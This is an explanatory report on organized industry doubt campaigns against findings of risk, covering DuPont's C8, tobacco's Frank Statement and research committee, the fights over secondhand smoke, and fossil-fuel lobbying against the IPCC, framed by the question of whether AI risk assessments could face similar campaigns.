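# Organized doubt campaigns against scientific findings of risk, and whether AI risk assessments face the same threat

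## What is a doubt campaign, and how does it differ from honest disagreement?

A doubt campaign is an organized, funded effort to make a finding of risk look less settled than the evidence shows, in order to prevent or delay action. Tobacco companies developed the method after a meeting in 1953, and other industries copied it. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 publications on corporate influence over science and its use in policy, and found the practice in eight industries: tobacco, alcohol, gambling, food and drink, pharmaceuticals, chemicals, fossil fuels and mining. The conditions for the same kind of dispute now exist in artificial intelligence, since researchers are reporting risks in a product that companies and governments have strong reasons to keep building.

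DuPont's private view of the risk from the chemical C8 differed from its public one. C8, or PFOA, is one of the PFAS, a family of synthetic compounds that barely break down. 3M manufactured it and DuPont used it to make Teflon. An internal DuPont document from 1970 recorded that the company's laboratory had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". In 1980 a communications memo shared by the two companies compared its toxicity to that of table salt. A survey of workers' pregnancies then found birth defects in two of eight babies. DuPont moved women away from the chemical, but in 1981 it told employees that it knew of no evidence that C8 had caused birth defects at DuPont. A 1991 draft press release about C8 in groundwater near a plant said the chemical had no known ill effects in humans at the levels detected. Harm to people, including kidney and testicular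 cancer, was not publicly established until 2011, by a science panel that DuPont had to fund under a legal settlement.

*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) bases this account on 39 documents that a lawyer obtained by suing DuPont. The set is small, and some of the statements in it could be defended. A chemical can be dangerous to breathe and harmless at trace levels in water, and two babies out of eight don't prove a cause. The message to employees is harder to excuse, because they never heard about the two babies. Even so, Gaber and colleagues judged that the companies had mostly stayed silent and had manufactured rather little doubt. A full doubt campaign also involves public argument, which can target several steps between a study and a law.

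### From a study to a rule

Governments seldom regulate based on one study. Researchers publish results, and others repeat or dispute them. An assessment body, which is a panel or agency that reviews research and issues formal judgments of risk, then weighs the evidence and states how likely and how severe the harm is. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Officials compare that judgment with a standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be before a government acts. A law can require the regulator to show that a product is harmful or require the maker to show that it is safe, so the same evidence may lead to regulation under one law but not the other.

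Interference can begin before a study reaches review. Legg and colleagues recount that when a Philip Morris scientist's research on nicotine addiction in rats produced results unfavorable to the company, it told him to kill the animals, close the laboratory and never publish. At the review stage, companies can contest how other people's data are interpreted. After one study linked the metal beryllium to lung cancer, scientists at a product-defense firm, a business that produces reanalyses and criticism for companies facing regulation, changed some parameters in the analysis, and the link was no longer statistically significant. The beryllium industry could then cite the resulting paper against the independent evidence. Publicity comes next. A public relations firm working for the chemical industry on dioxin, a toxic by-product of manufacturing, arranged more than 400 media interviews in five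 months.

The most ambitious doubt campaigns try to raise the standard of proof, because a stricter standard protects every product it covers, while discrediting one study protects one product for a while. In the 1990s the tobacco industry promoted the principle that regulators should disregard any hazard with a relative risk of two or less, and tried to get it written into European rules. Relative risk is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among everyone else. For second-hand smoke it is about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, so the rule would have required regulators to disregard both.

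The threshold might reasonably matter to a court deciding whether smoke "more likely than not" caused one plaintiff's illness. If RR is the relative risk, the exposure accounts for (RR − 1)/RR of the cases among exposed people, and this share passes one half when RR passes two. A regulator, though, is concerned with harm across a population. If 1,000 people would have died of heart disease anyway, a relative risk of 1.3 means 300 more deaths, which count even if no one can identify those 300 people. The European effort failed.

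### Consensus and the uncertainty that remains

Scientific consensus is broad, though not necessarily unanimous, agreement among the researchers who study a question on what the evidence shows. In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, the philosopher Miller treats the complete absence of dissent as suspicious, because coercion or groupthink would explain it better than knowledge would. He gives three signs that agreement probably reflects knowledge. The researchers mean the same things by their terms and share basic assumptions. Their evidence comes from a variety of methods that support the same conclusion. The people who agree are also socially diverse, with different politics and jobs in both the public and private sectors, for instance.

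Agreement can also be measured directly. In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo, Alfano and colleagues (2024) had coordinators at each institution email their own scientists a single statement with a five-point scale for the reply, which took about ten seconds. According to Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* (2024), 6,807 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries responded, or 33.9 percent of those invited. A count like this can be used to check the claim that "scientists disagree". Critics object that science is about truth and not about what most scientists think, but Harald Wiltsche, who coordinated the survey in Sweden, told Linköping University (2025) that this misses the point of the study. The objection would apply if anyone offered the count as proof. The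 survey is still a limited check, because two thirds of those invited did not answer and a poll cannot show whether an agreement has Miller's three marks.

Some uncertainty always remains, even when scientists strongly agree. Samples are finite, measurements contain errors, and settling many questions about people would require experiments that nobody can run. Assessment bodies therefore state how strongly the evidence supports their conclusions. The IPCC wrote in 1995 that "the balance of evidence" suggested a human influence on the climate, and in 2013 that the influence was "clear". Neither report claimed certainty, so anyone who demands it can object to both.

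A study can miss a real harm, so failing to find one doesn't show that a substance is safe. Many researchers call a result statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one so extreme less than 5% of the time. Miller points out that applying this convention to a suspect chemical means assuming it is safe by default and leaving the burden of proof on whoever suspects harm. A small study will then usually find no significant effect, whether or not the chemical is harmful. For example, if a disease strikes one person in 1,000 and exposure doubles that rate, a study of 31 exposed workers has about a 94% chance of including no cases.

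In 1978, DuPont's physician reviewed the records of 31 employees. He was "disturbed" to find borderline elevated liver readings in 60 percent of them, but called the readings clinically insignificant and the group too small for valid statistics. He was right about the statistics, but that meant the records could neither establish harm nor rule it out. Finding out required a larger study, which, as Gaber and colleagues note, the company did not pursue. When the harm is uncertain, it may also turn out to be worse than the best estimate as easily as milder.

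How much evidence to demand depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Philosophers call this inductive risk. Miller allows that a regulator might reasonably accept a significance threshold of seven percent instead of five, or presume a substance dangerous until its maker shows otherwise. But he rejects a threshold of 45 percent, because "significant" would then mean hardly more than a coin toss, and he rejects any threshold that rules out a possible answer from the start.

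### Honest doubt and strategic doubt

Science needs people who object. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and Dan Shechtman described crystals whose patterns never repeat. Both ideas began as marginal dissent and later became accepted. Even mistaken objections can expose weak points in a theory that is basically right.

In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute forecast how doubt about AI risk might become political and distinguished intellectual skepticism from politicized skepticism. Intellectual skepticism aims at a better understanding of the question. Politicized skepticism is public doubt meant to achieve some other outcome, such as avoiding regulation. This report uses the term "honest doubt" for the first, which is voiced to get the answer right whoever benefits, and "strategic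 doubt" for the second.

Baum added that one statement can be both honest and strategic. A company scientist may sincerely think a study is weak and also know that saying so will please the employer. A lobbyist can also make strategic use of an independent academic's honest objection by repeating it to legislators for years after other researchers have answered it. Because the lobbyist and the academic use the same words, one has to distinguish honest from strategic doubt by looking at what the people repeating the words know, who pays them, and what they do when new evidence arrives.

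### Five signs of a campaign

Five kinds of conduct suggest that an organized effort lies behind the doubt:

1. private knowledge that contradicts public claims;
2. hidden funding;
3. selective sharing, which means publishing or promoting only the genuine results that favor one side;
4. a standard of proof that rises as evidence arrives;
5. attacks on scientists in place of their findings.

Private knowledge is the most telling of these signs, and usually the last to surface. The C8 documents came out through a lawsuit, decades after DuPont wrote the early ones. They also need careful reading, because people in a large company hold many opinions, and one toxicologist's worries may not reflect the company's view.

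Hidden funding is easier to catch while a dispute is still going on. A front group is an organization that looks independent but takes its money or direction from an interested party. Coca-Cola created one, the Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness, to give health professionals its version of nutrition science. The concealment matters because open funding proves little about the quality of the work. Five of the studies that Legg and colleagues reviewed had authors with declared ties to the industries under study, yet these studies described much the same corporate strategies as the rest.

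Selective sharing doesn't require a false statement. Miller retells a 2001 case in which an industry researcher fed ladybugs corn that carried an engineered toxin against rootworms. After eight days, nearly all of the ladybugs were dead. In a later experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and pronounced the corn safe, using data that could have been entirely accurate.

A moving standard of proof shows up only over time. David Egilman and a co-author, quoted by Legg and colleagues, described companies that demanded animal studies when a chemical caused cancer in people but not in animals, and human studies when it caused cancer in animals but not in people. Asking for more evidence is ordinary scientific caution, but it is a warning sign when the demand changes each time someone meets it, always in a way that causes delay.

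The lead industry personally attacked one researcher who studied lead's effects on children, calling the researcher an "over-emotional, untrustworthy anti-lead fanatic", but this did not address the measurements. Campaigners for regulation can also attack the scientist and ignore the finding, as when they dismiss a study merely because a company paid for it.

None of the five signs is enough on its own to identify a doubt campaign. In *The science of spin*, Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) compared five documented cases: tobacco, coal, sugar, the maker of the weedkiller atrazine, and a think tank that disputed global warming. They counted 28 tactics, five of which appeared in every case, including misrepresenting data, recruiting reputable supporters and attacking the design of unwelcome studies. But they chose cases already notorious for manufactured doubt and had no comparison group of honest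 disputes. Peer reviewers also routinely criticize study design. A sign is useful evidence only to the extent that it is more common in campaigns than among honest critics. Consistent with this, Goldberg and Vandenberg advise giving more weight to suppressing information than to holding a one-sided conference, and more to several tactics together than to any one. They concede that intent often can't be determined.

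### Why motive does not settle truth

It is hard to tell a doubt campaign from honest disagreement by the doubters' motives. *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) discusses an offer by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, to pay scientists $10,000 for results that contradicted the IPCC's fourth report. The offer looks plainly wrong, but Biddle and Leuschner found it surprisingly hard to say why. Scientists who work within an established theory routinely set out to obtain a particular result, and ambition and money can help science by spreading researchers across approaches they would otherwise neglect. Dissenters who cared only about profit would probably do harm, but some climate skeptics believe what they say, and it is nearly impossible to prove that a person has no concern for truth.

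They proposed a test that doesn't require knowing dissenters' motives. Dissent does harm when wrongly rejecting the finding would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks accepted standards, it reduces risk to producers by increasing risk to the public, and those two risks fall on different people. Critics soon found harmful dissent that the test misses. Denying that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, works against the interests of drug companies, so it doesn't meet the condition about protecting producers. *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, a 2017 reply, dropped hidden agendas from the core of the account and attributed the damage to skewed science combined with effective public dissemination.

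The definition of a doubt campaign should include purpose, because nobody runs a campaign by accident. But memos and payments that are evidence of a campaign are not evidence about whether the finding under attack is correct. We can judge that only from the research, and a cynical lobbyist may have spotted a real error in it.

Philosophers disagree about whether to rely on these tests. De Melo-Martín and Intemann's *The Fight Against Doubt* argues that the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent are flawed and that the usual responses to it can make matters worse. Elliott's *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments* describes a school of thought that would leave the dissenters alone and change the social conditions that make their dissent damaging. Miller, who defends his own criteria, grants that addressing the underlying causes may be the better strategy. But he adds that this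 isn't always practicable, and that officials have to decide which scientists to trust in the meantime.

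## How did the tobacco industry create the method?

American cigarette companies put their campaign together in three weeks, between a meeting at New York's Plaza Hotel on December 14, 1953, and a newspaper advertisement on January 4, 1954. Most of what historians know about those weeks comes from internal papers that lawsuits later made public. The U.S. Department of Justice (2003) assembled many of them for its racketeering suit against the companies, so its account is one side's case. But the judge accepted most of the government's allegations in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (Kessler, 2006).

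### The evidence by 1953

*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, connected smoking with lung cancer in 1939, but the findings that alarmed the industry came later. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer in London hospitals with 649 male patients who had other illnesses. Two of the men with lung cancer were nonsmokers, compared with 27 of the other patients. Late in 1953 Ernst Wynder, Evarts Graham and Adele Croninger reported that 44% of the mice whose backs they had painted with cigarette tar developed skin cancer.

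Neither result was conclusive on its own. Smokers in the London study might have differed from nonsmokers in some other way that causes cancer, and results from mouse skin might not apply to human lungs. But neither weakness could explain both results. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed the literature for his employer in February 1953 and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the link.

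Kessler found that scientists had reached no consensus before the Surgeon General's report of 1964. The industry had been allowed to vet the members of the committee that produced the report. In 1953 it was therefore possible to doubt the link honestly, and some distinguished scientists did. The companies began by describing a real disagreement and kept describing it in the same words long after it had ended.

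### Three weeks in December

Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, telegraphed the heads of the other major companies to propose a joint response to the bad publicity. Only Liggett stayed away, because its managers felt that "the proper procedure is to ignore the whole controversy". The others judged the problem "extremely serious and worthy of drastic action" and turned to Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm. According to court records described in The Washington Times (2009), they also agreed not to advertise any brand as safer than the rest. A health claim for one cigarette would have implied that the others were dangerous.

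Hill & Knowlton's staff wrote in an early planning memo, "There is only one problem -- confidence, and how to establish it". They expected "a perhaps long interim when scientific doubts must remain", and they thought no list of arguments for and against would calm a smoker who felt afraid with every cigarette. The firm's founder, John Hill, persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. On December 24 the firm proposed a joint committee to sponsor independent research, which the companies would announce as news and in advertisements. The executives accepted the plan four days later.

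Timothy Hartnett, the president of Brown & Williamson, wrote that month that cancer research could be "only half an answer". He wrote that the other half was public relations, and that one of the roughest hurdles would be handling "significantly negative research results" if they came.

Sugar producers had already set up a research foundation in 1943 to fund work that supported their position, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. The tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* argues that sugar companies invented many of the methods usually credited to tobacco. Hockett could have brought techniques with him, but he arrived in November, ten months after the advertisement, so he can't have supplied the original plan.

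### The Frank Statement

"A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" filled a page in 448 newspapers. The fourteen companies and growers' groups that signed it began with the mouse experiments, the evidence readers could most easily dismiss, and acknowledged that the experimenters were "doctors of professional standing". They then attributed four points to unnamed "distinguished authorities": that lung cancer has many possible causes, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, that nobody had proved smoking was a cause, and that the statistics could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life.

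The first point was true and still is. The second was defensible in January 1954. Whether the third was true depends on what counts as proof, which the signers didn't define. The fourth was a poor answer to Doll and Hill, because their patients all lived modern lives but differed in their smoking.

The signers also accepted people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and pledged money for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They said a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would direct the work, advised by a board of scientists with no interest in the cigarette business. They named no date by which they expected an answer and no result that would change their minds, even though paying for an inquiry makes a company look as though it wants the answer.

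### What the research committee funded

The new body was the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. Its first budget was $1.2 million. Each cigarette maker pledged three eighths of a cent for every thousand cigarettes it had produced in 1953, or less than three cents for a pack-a-day smoker's yearly supply. Hill & Knowlton supplied the first staff and office space, and one of its executives served as secretary. Hartnett became full-time chairman the day after he retired from Brown & Williamson.

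Scientists hesitated to join the committee's advisory board, but seven of the nine invited accepted. The two who refused both had connections to the National Cancer Institute. The board chose the geneticist Clarence Cook Little as its chairman, and he soon became scientific director as well. Little had long believed that heredity was central to cancer, and he probably meant what he said about smoking. An industry can spread doubt without bribing anyone if it finds a respected person who already has doubts.

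Most of the grants funded research on the genetics of cancer, its environmental causes and the basic biology of disease. The U.S. Department of Justice claimed that virtually none of the research addressed the pressing questions about smoke itself, which is probably too strong. In a 1962 internal analysis, Alan Rodgman, who headed chemical research at R.J. Reynolds, cited committee studies that had isolated carcinogens in smoke and produced tumors with it, according to SourceWatch's *1962 Analysis of the Smoking and Health Problem*. Still, people close to the industry shared the government's general view. Two British scientists who visited in 1964 reported that the council supported "only fundamental research of little relevance to present day problems".

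Much of this research was good science, which made it more useful to the industry. Suppose smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by nine and dirty air raises it by a third. A sound study of dirty air would identify another cause without showing that cigarettes are any less harmful. But each new cause makes the old one seem less certain to a newspaper reader, and it supports the argument that cancer is complicated and everyone should wait for more research.

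A trait that made people both inclined to smoke and prone to lung cancer could have explained the link between the two without cigarettes being the cause. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who consulted for British tobacco manufacturers, argued that genes might have this effect. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated what his explanation would require. Suppose smoking has no effect on cancer, but a share *p* of smokers and a smaller share *q* of nonsmokers carry a trait that multiplies their risk by *k*. Smokers will then get cancer at (1 + *p*(*k* − 1)) / (1 + *q*(*k* − 1)) times the rate of nonsmokers. However large *k* is, this ratio stays below *p*/*q*. So if smokers get lung cancer at nine times the rate of nonsmokers, the trait must be more than nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found such a trait. An honest skeptic could still look for one, but it was no longer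 adequate to reply that the statistics proved nothing.

The committee kept making that reply anyway, writing in its 1978 report that statistical associations with smoking "are not proof of cause and effect".

The industry also spread its message widely. In April 1954 Hill & Knowlton sent a booklet of skeptical excerpts to 176,800 doctors and 15,000 press contacts. A newsletter, *Tobacco and Health*, reached a circulation of 520,000 by 1962, with about 315,000 copies going to doctors, dentists and medical schools. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* quotes one of its headlines, "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns". Hill & Knowlton learned the contents of Surgeon General Leroy Burney's assessment of the evidence against cigarettes before he published it in November 1959. The firm gave reporters a statement from Little dismissing the evidence as old, and the rebuttal ran in the same news stories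 as the finding.

Some of the committee's scientific advisers disliked having their names attached to this publicity. Partly for that reason, the companies moved much of it to a separate body, the Tobacco Institute, in 1958. Over the next four decades, they gave the Institute more than $618 million and the research council's general fund about $473 million.

Lawyers also came to control part of the research. The companies paid for "special projects" outside the ordinary grant program, and *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) documents how attorneys helped select the work. A federal judge who read some of the files in private concluded, in an opinion that PBS published, that the industry had used attorney-client privilege to hide potentially adverse results. An appeals court later removed him from the case over the appearance of bias. But Brown & Williamson's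 own general counsel, Addison Yeaman, had also raised concerns, writing in 1963 that the research committee "was conceived as a public relations gesture" and had functioned as one.

### "Doubt is our product"

The most famous sentence about the campaign, "Doubt is our product", comes from the nine-page "Smoking and Health Proposal", written in 1969, fifteen years after the campaign began. The proposal describes doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and as a means of establishing a controversy. Later writers sometimes credit the line to the wrong company. The proposal belongs to the Brown & Williamson records, which the University of California, San Francisco holds in its archive of industry documents.

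Its authorship is less certain. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* makes an "educated guess" that Robert Pittman, a marketing supervisor, wrote it, based on a memo in which the executive John Burgard ordered the project. Trinity College's *Fake News* lists the author as unknown, which seems safer.

The document containing the line was about cigarette advertising, though people often read the line as a confession by the whole industry. The planners proposed printing defensive text about smoking and health beside the pictures, and Brown & Williamson later developed such advertisements for its KOOL brand and tested them on focus groups. The planners also wrote of a chance to present "the real facts about smoking and health", and an accompanying page called the link to lung cancer a "false conviction". They may have believed this. Akselrad and Proctor (2026), in *INDRA*, caution that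 historians can't always take such archives at face value, since some employees wrote with future lawsuits in mind. That concern applies more to reassuring memos than to embarrassing ones.

A 1972 memo by Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, is better evidence of a deliberate industry-wide strategy. Panzer told the Institute's president that for nearly twenty years the industry had relied on a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" (quoted in SourceWatch). He was describing the strategy to someone who already knew it because he wanted to propose a new one.

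### Secondhand smoke and the EPA

Tobacco companies could argue that smokers had chosen their risk, but not that waiters or smokers' children had, so evidence that secondhand smoke caused disease gave governments a reason to ban smoking in workplaces and restaurants. The European Environment Agency traces the industry's efforts to influence this evidence to the 1970s and sees them as a repeat of its conduct in the 1950s. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* describes Philip Morris's later international strategy, which called for regional teams of "independent" experts overseen by a coordinating scientist and American lawyers.

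By 1990 the companies were facing a formal risk assessment of secondhand smoke by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Landman and Glantz (2009) describe a "sand in the gears" strategy, in which Philip Morris designed political and administrative obstacles and Thomas Bliley, a congressman from Virginia, helped put them in place. Landman and Glantz found that this delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. In it, the EPA classed secondhand smoke as a known human carcinogen and estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American nonsmokers.

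Ellen Merlo, a Philip Morris executive, wrote early in 1993 that the company's "overriding objective" was to discredit the EPA's report on secondhand smoke. That year Philip Morris had a public relations firm, APCO Associates, create a front group called The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, or TASSC. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz traced its origins in *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* (2001). APCO advised the company to launch the group outside the big national media, whose reporters might be cynical, and to mix secondhand smoke with unrelated disputes over regulation. Other industries and a number of scientists joined. Criticism of the EPA that would have looked self-serving coming from a cigarette company could then pass for a general concern about scientific standards. The same campaign over standards produced the proposal that regulators disregard any relative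 risk of two or less.

Some of the criticism had substance. The EPA had reported its pooled result for lung cancer with a 90% confidence interval, which is narrower than the usual 95% interval and makes an effect easier to call significant. The agency argued that decades of research on smokers justified testing only for harm, since nobody expected secondhand smoke to prevent cancer. That argument is reasonable, but changing a convention in a contested assessment gave opponents an easy objection. In 1998 a federal judge threw out the lung cancer findings, partly because the EPA had departed from accepted procedure. An appeals court reversed him in 2002, but only on the ground that the report was not the kind of agency action a court could review. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Federal Court Ruling Upholding EPA* nevertheless presented the decision as a victory for the science.

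### The IARC study

Philip Morris also planned its response to a study before the study had produced results. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, was measuring the effect of secondhand smoke by comparing lung cancer patients with healthy people and other patients in seven European countries. *Tobacco Industry Efforts Subverting International Agency for Research on Cancer's Second-Hand Smoke Study* (Ong and Glantz, 2000) reconstructs the plan from company documents. Philip Morris intended to shape press coverage, lobby governments against new smoking restrictions, and commission research to counter the expected findings.

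IARC's study cost about $2 million over ten years. Philip Morris planned to spend $2 million on its response in a single year, and up to $4 million more on research. It therefore planned to spend at least ten times as much per year contesting the finding as IARC spent, on average, producing it. The company may not have spent the full amount, but the plan shows how cheaply a cigarette maker could outspend a public research body.

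The 1998 result was easy to misreport. Nonsmokers who lived with smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% lower to 44% higher. Because that range includes zero, the result was not statistically significant. In March, months before the study appeared in a journal, Britain's *Sunday Telegraph* announced that passive smoking did not cause cancer. Ong and Glantz found that British American Tobacco had helped promote this interpretation. But the estimate was close to the one the EPA had reached from American studies, and an interval that extends to a 44% increase can't show that passive smoking is safe. In 2002 an IARC working group reviewed all the evidence and classified secondhand smoke as carcinogenic to humans.

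### Who wrote the reviews

Officials and doctors rarely read every study on a question, so they depend on review articles. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero tested whether authors' ties to the tobacco industry predicted what their reviews concluded. They collected 106 English-language reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors rated each article's quality and classified its conclusion without knowing who had written it or what the study's hypotheses were. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the industry if they were known to have taken its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

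| Authors | Concluded not harmful | Concluded harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to the tobacco industry | 29 | 2 |
| No known tie | 10 | 65 |

Barnes and Bero then adjusted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were still about 88 times as high when an author had an industry tie. That estimate is imprecise (95% interval 16 to 477) because only two affiliated reviews found harm. None of the other factors predicted the conclusion, so a reader could not have spotted the slanted reviews by checking their quality or whether they were peer reviewed.

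The study can't show whether money changed the authors' minds or the companies picked people who already agreed with them, as they may have done with Little. Either way, the pattern has lasted. Tobacco in Australia cites a 2017 review of tobacco papers in one toxicology journal, which found that 76% of the papers with industry-affiliated authors had conclusions that favored the industry and none had unfavorable ones.

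To someone judging the state of the science in 1995, experts would have seemed seriously split, since 37% of all the reviews concluded that secondhand smoke was not harmful. Only 13% of the reviews by authors with no known industry tie reached that conclusion.

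## How did fossil-fuel interests attack an international assessment?

Tobacco companies mostly fought individual scientists and national agencies, while companies that produced or burned fossil fuels faced an assessment run by many governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988 under two United Nations agencies, reviews published research and does none of its own. Delegates from its member states, including oil exporters, then approve a summary word by word. In 1995 the panel concluded for the first time that people were probably changing the climate. Within months, an industry coalition accused one of the report's lead authors of doctoring it.

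### What Exxon's scientists projected

Exxon built a climate research program in the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) found 16 projections of global temperature in 12 company documents from 1977 to 2003. Twelve of the 16 came from models that company scientists had built or run, mostly with academic partners. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between it and the observed trend included zero. Ten of the 16 (63%) met this test. If each graph or table counts once, however many emissions scenarios it shows, the result is 10 of 12 (83%).

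The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, plus or minus 0.04°C. Eighteen academic and government models from roughly the same years averaged 0.19°C.

A forecast can be right by luck, for example if its model is too sensitive to carbon dioxide but its author underestimates how much of the gas there will be. Supran and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which divides warming by radiative forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance that drives the warming. When carbon dioxide rises from a concentration C₀ to C₁, the forcing is about 5.35 × ln(C₁/C₀) watts per square meter, or 3.7 for a doubling. Multiplying 3.7 by the ratio of warming to forcing gives the warming that each projection implied for a doubling. Twelve of the 16 projections passed this test.

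A projection with wide error bars passes both tests more easily. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, so Exxon had no secret physics and knew what other climate scientists knew. Company scientists also estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural swings. The median estimate across 11 documents from 1979 to 1985 was 2000, plus or minus five years. In 1995, the IPCC announced that it had found such warming.

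Exxon and Mobil expressed more doubt about human-caused warming to newspaper readers than in their research or internal papers. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, sorted 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the merged company by audience. Of the documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed publications and 80% of the internal papers accepted that people were warming the planet. Among the paid, editorial-style pieces in The New York Times, 12% accepted it and 81% expressed doubt.

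The 80% figure depends on how Supran and Oreskes treated early doubts. They excused doubt about whether the planet was warming in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubt about the human role in documents up to 1995, because the IPCC had not yet settled those points. Without that allowance, only 3 of 18 internal papers accepted human-caused warming without expressing doubt, while 11 mixed acceptance with doubt. For instance, a 1982 Exxon briefing estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.3 to 3.1°C but also reported "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming", both of which were reasonable statements at the time.

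But the advertisements included only the part of that message about uncertainty, and did so for years after it was outdated. In 1997 Mobil told readers that nobody yet knew "what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". An internal Exxon memo from 1988 had already described a plan to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect.

### The Global Climate Coalition and its primer

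The main industry lobby on climate in the 1990s was the Global Climate Coalition. The National Association of Manufacturers started it in June 1989 with 16 organizations, and it had 79 by mid-1991. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, found that electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up 45% of its membership on average. The big oil companies were represented from the start through their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute. The coalition recorded spending $8.3 million over its lifetime, a small amount for a lobby of that size.

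By 1990 the Global Climate Coalition had settled on three arguments it would use for a decade: the science was uncertain, cutting emissions would cost too much, and developing countries had to share the burden. At a press conference in 1992, it presented the scientists Patrick Michaels and S. Fred Singer, who claimed there was essentially no scientific evidence for global warming.

The coalition also had its own competent scientists. In December 1995 Lenny Bernstein of Mobil, who co-chaired its science committee, drafted a primer on climate science for the members. He wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions "is well established and cannot be denied", according to Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*. He also reviewed contrarian scientists' alternative theories, including Michaels's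 work, and found them unconvincing. The committee cut that review before publication, according to Climate Investigations Center's *The Voice of Industry*.

The coalition kept promoting the contrarians after its own expert had told it, in a section deleted from the primer, that their theories failed. That is more damaging than the rest of the primer, which doesn't quite prove, as people sometimes claim, that the coalition knew the IPCC was right. Someone can accept that greenhouse gases warm the climate and still doubt that the warming has shown up yet.

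### How chapter 8 found a human influence

Chapter 8 of the IPCC's second report examined whether the climate was changing more than it would naturally and, if so, whether people were a cause. The evidence had been weak. Models that included only carbon dioxide implied that the world had warmed by about 1°C over the previous century, twice the measured amount, and that the Northern Hemisphere had warmed faster than the Southern. Michaels had pointed out the mismatch, and *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) acknowledges that he was correct.

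Then modelers added sulfate particles, which come from burning coal and oil and cool mainly the Northern Hemisphere. The simulated pattern of warming now looked like the real one, and the match improved over time. Scientists call such a pattern a fingerprint. A brighter sun would have left a different fingerprint because it would have warmed the upper atmosphere, which was cooling, partly because of ozone loss. The match alone still had about a 10% chance of being a coincidence, but it agreed with basic physics and with records of past climates in tree rings and ice.

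Benjamin Santer, the chapter's lead author, defended these results in July 1995 before about six dozen scientists in Asheville, North Carolina. After dinner, a dozen of them spent nearly three hours on a single paragraph of the summary. About three quarters of the published paragraph is caveats, and it ends with the judgment that the balance of evidence suggests "a discernible human influence on global climate".

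### Oil exporters in Madrid

Delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid that November to approve the summary. Saudi Arabia, supported by Kuwait, led the opposition to chapter 8 and wanted weaker, more qualified language. Most of the other objections came from fellow oil exporters or poorer countries, and Kenya's delegate moved to drop the chapter. The word "discernible" was a compromise, since an earlier draft had called the human influence "appreciable".

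Stephen Schneider, a climatologist who took part, recalled that Saudi delegates often objected soon after the Global Climate Coalition's representative had passed them notes. He was a party to the dispute and wrote partly from memory. By his account, the chair then asked the objecting countries to work out new wording with the chapter's authors. Delegates from more than half a dozen countries, including Kenya, spent most of a day doing so, but Saudi Arabia sent nobody.

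When the authors brought back a revised text, the Saudis objected again. Santer asked why the Saudis had skipped the session, and their head delegate replied that he had "only a small delegation". The Kenyan, his country's only representative, then stood up and said that his delegation was small too, but he had managed to attend and now thought the chapter was well written. By Schneider's account, that stopped the opposition from spreading.

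Because the IPCC works by consensus, Saudi Arabia could weaken a finding by withholding agreement, without having to show that the fingerprint studies were wrong. A company can't do this itself and needs a friendly delegation to do it. Governments can also distance themselves from a report after it is finished. In December 2018, two months after the IPCC's member governments had approved the summary of its report on 1.5°C of warming, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

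### The charge of tampering

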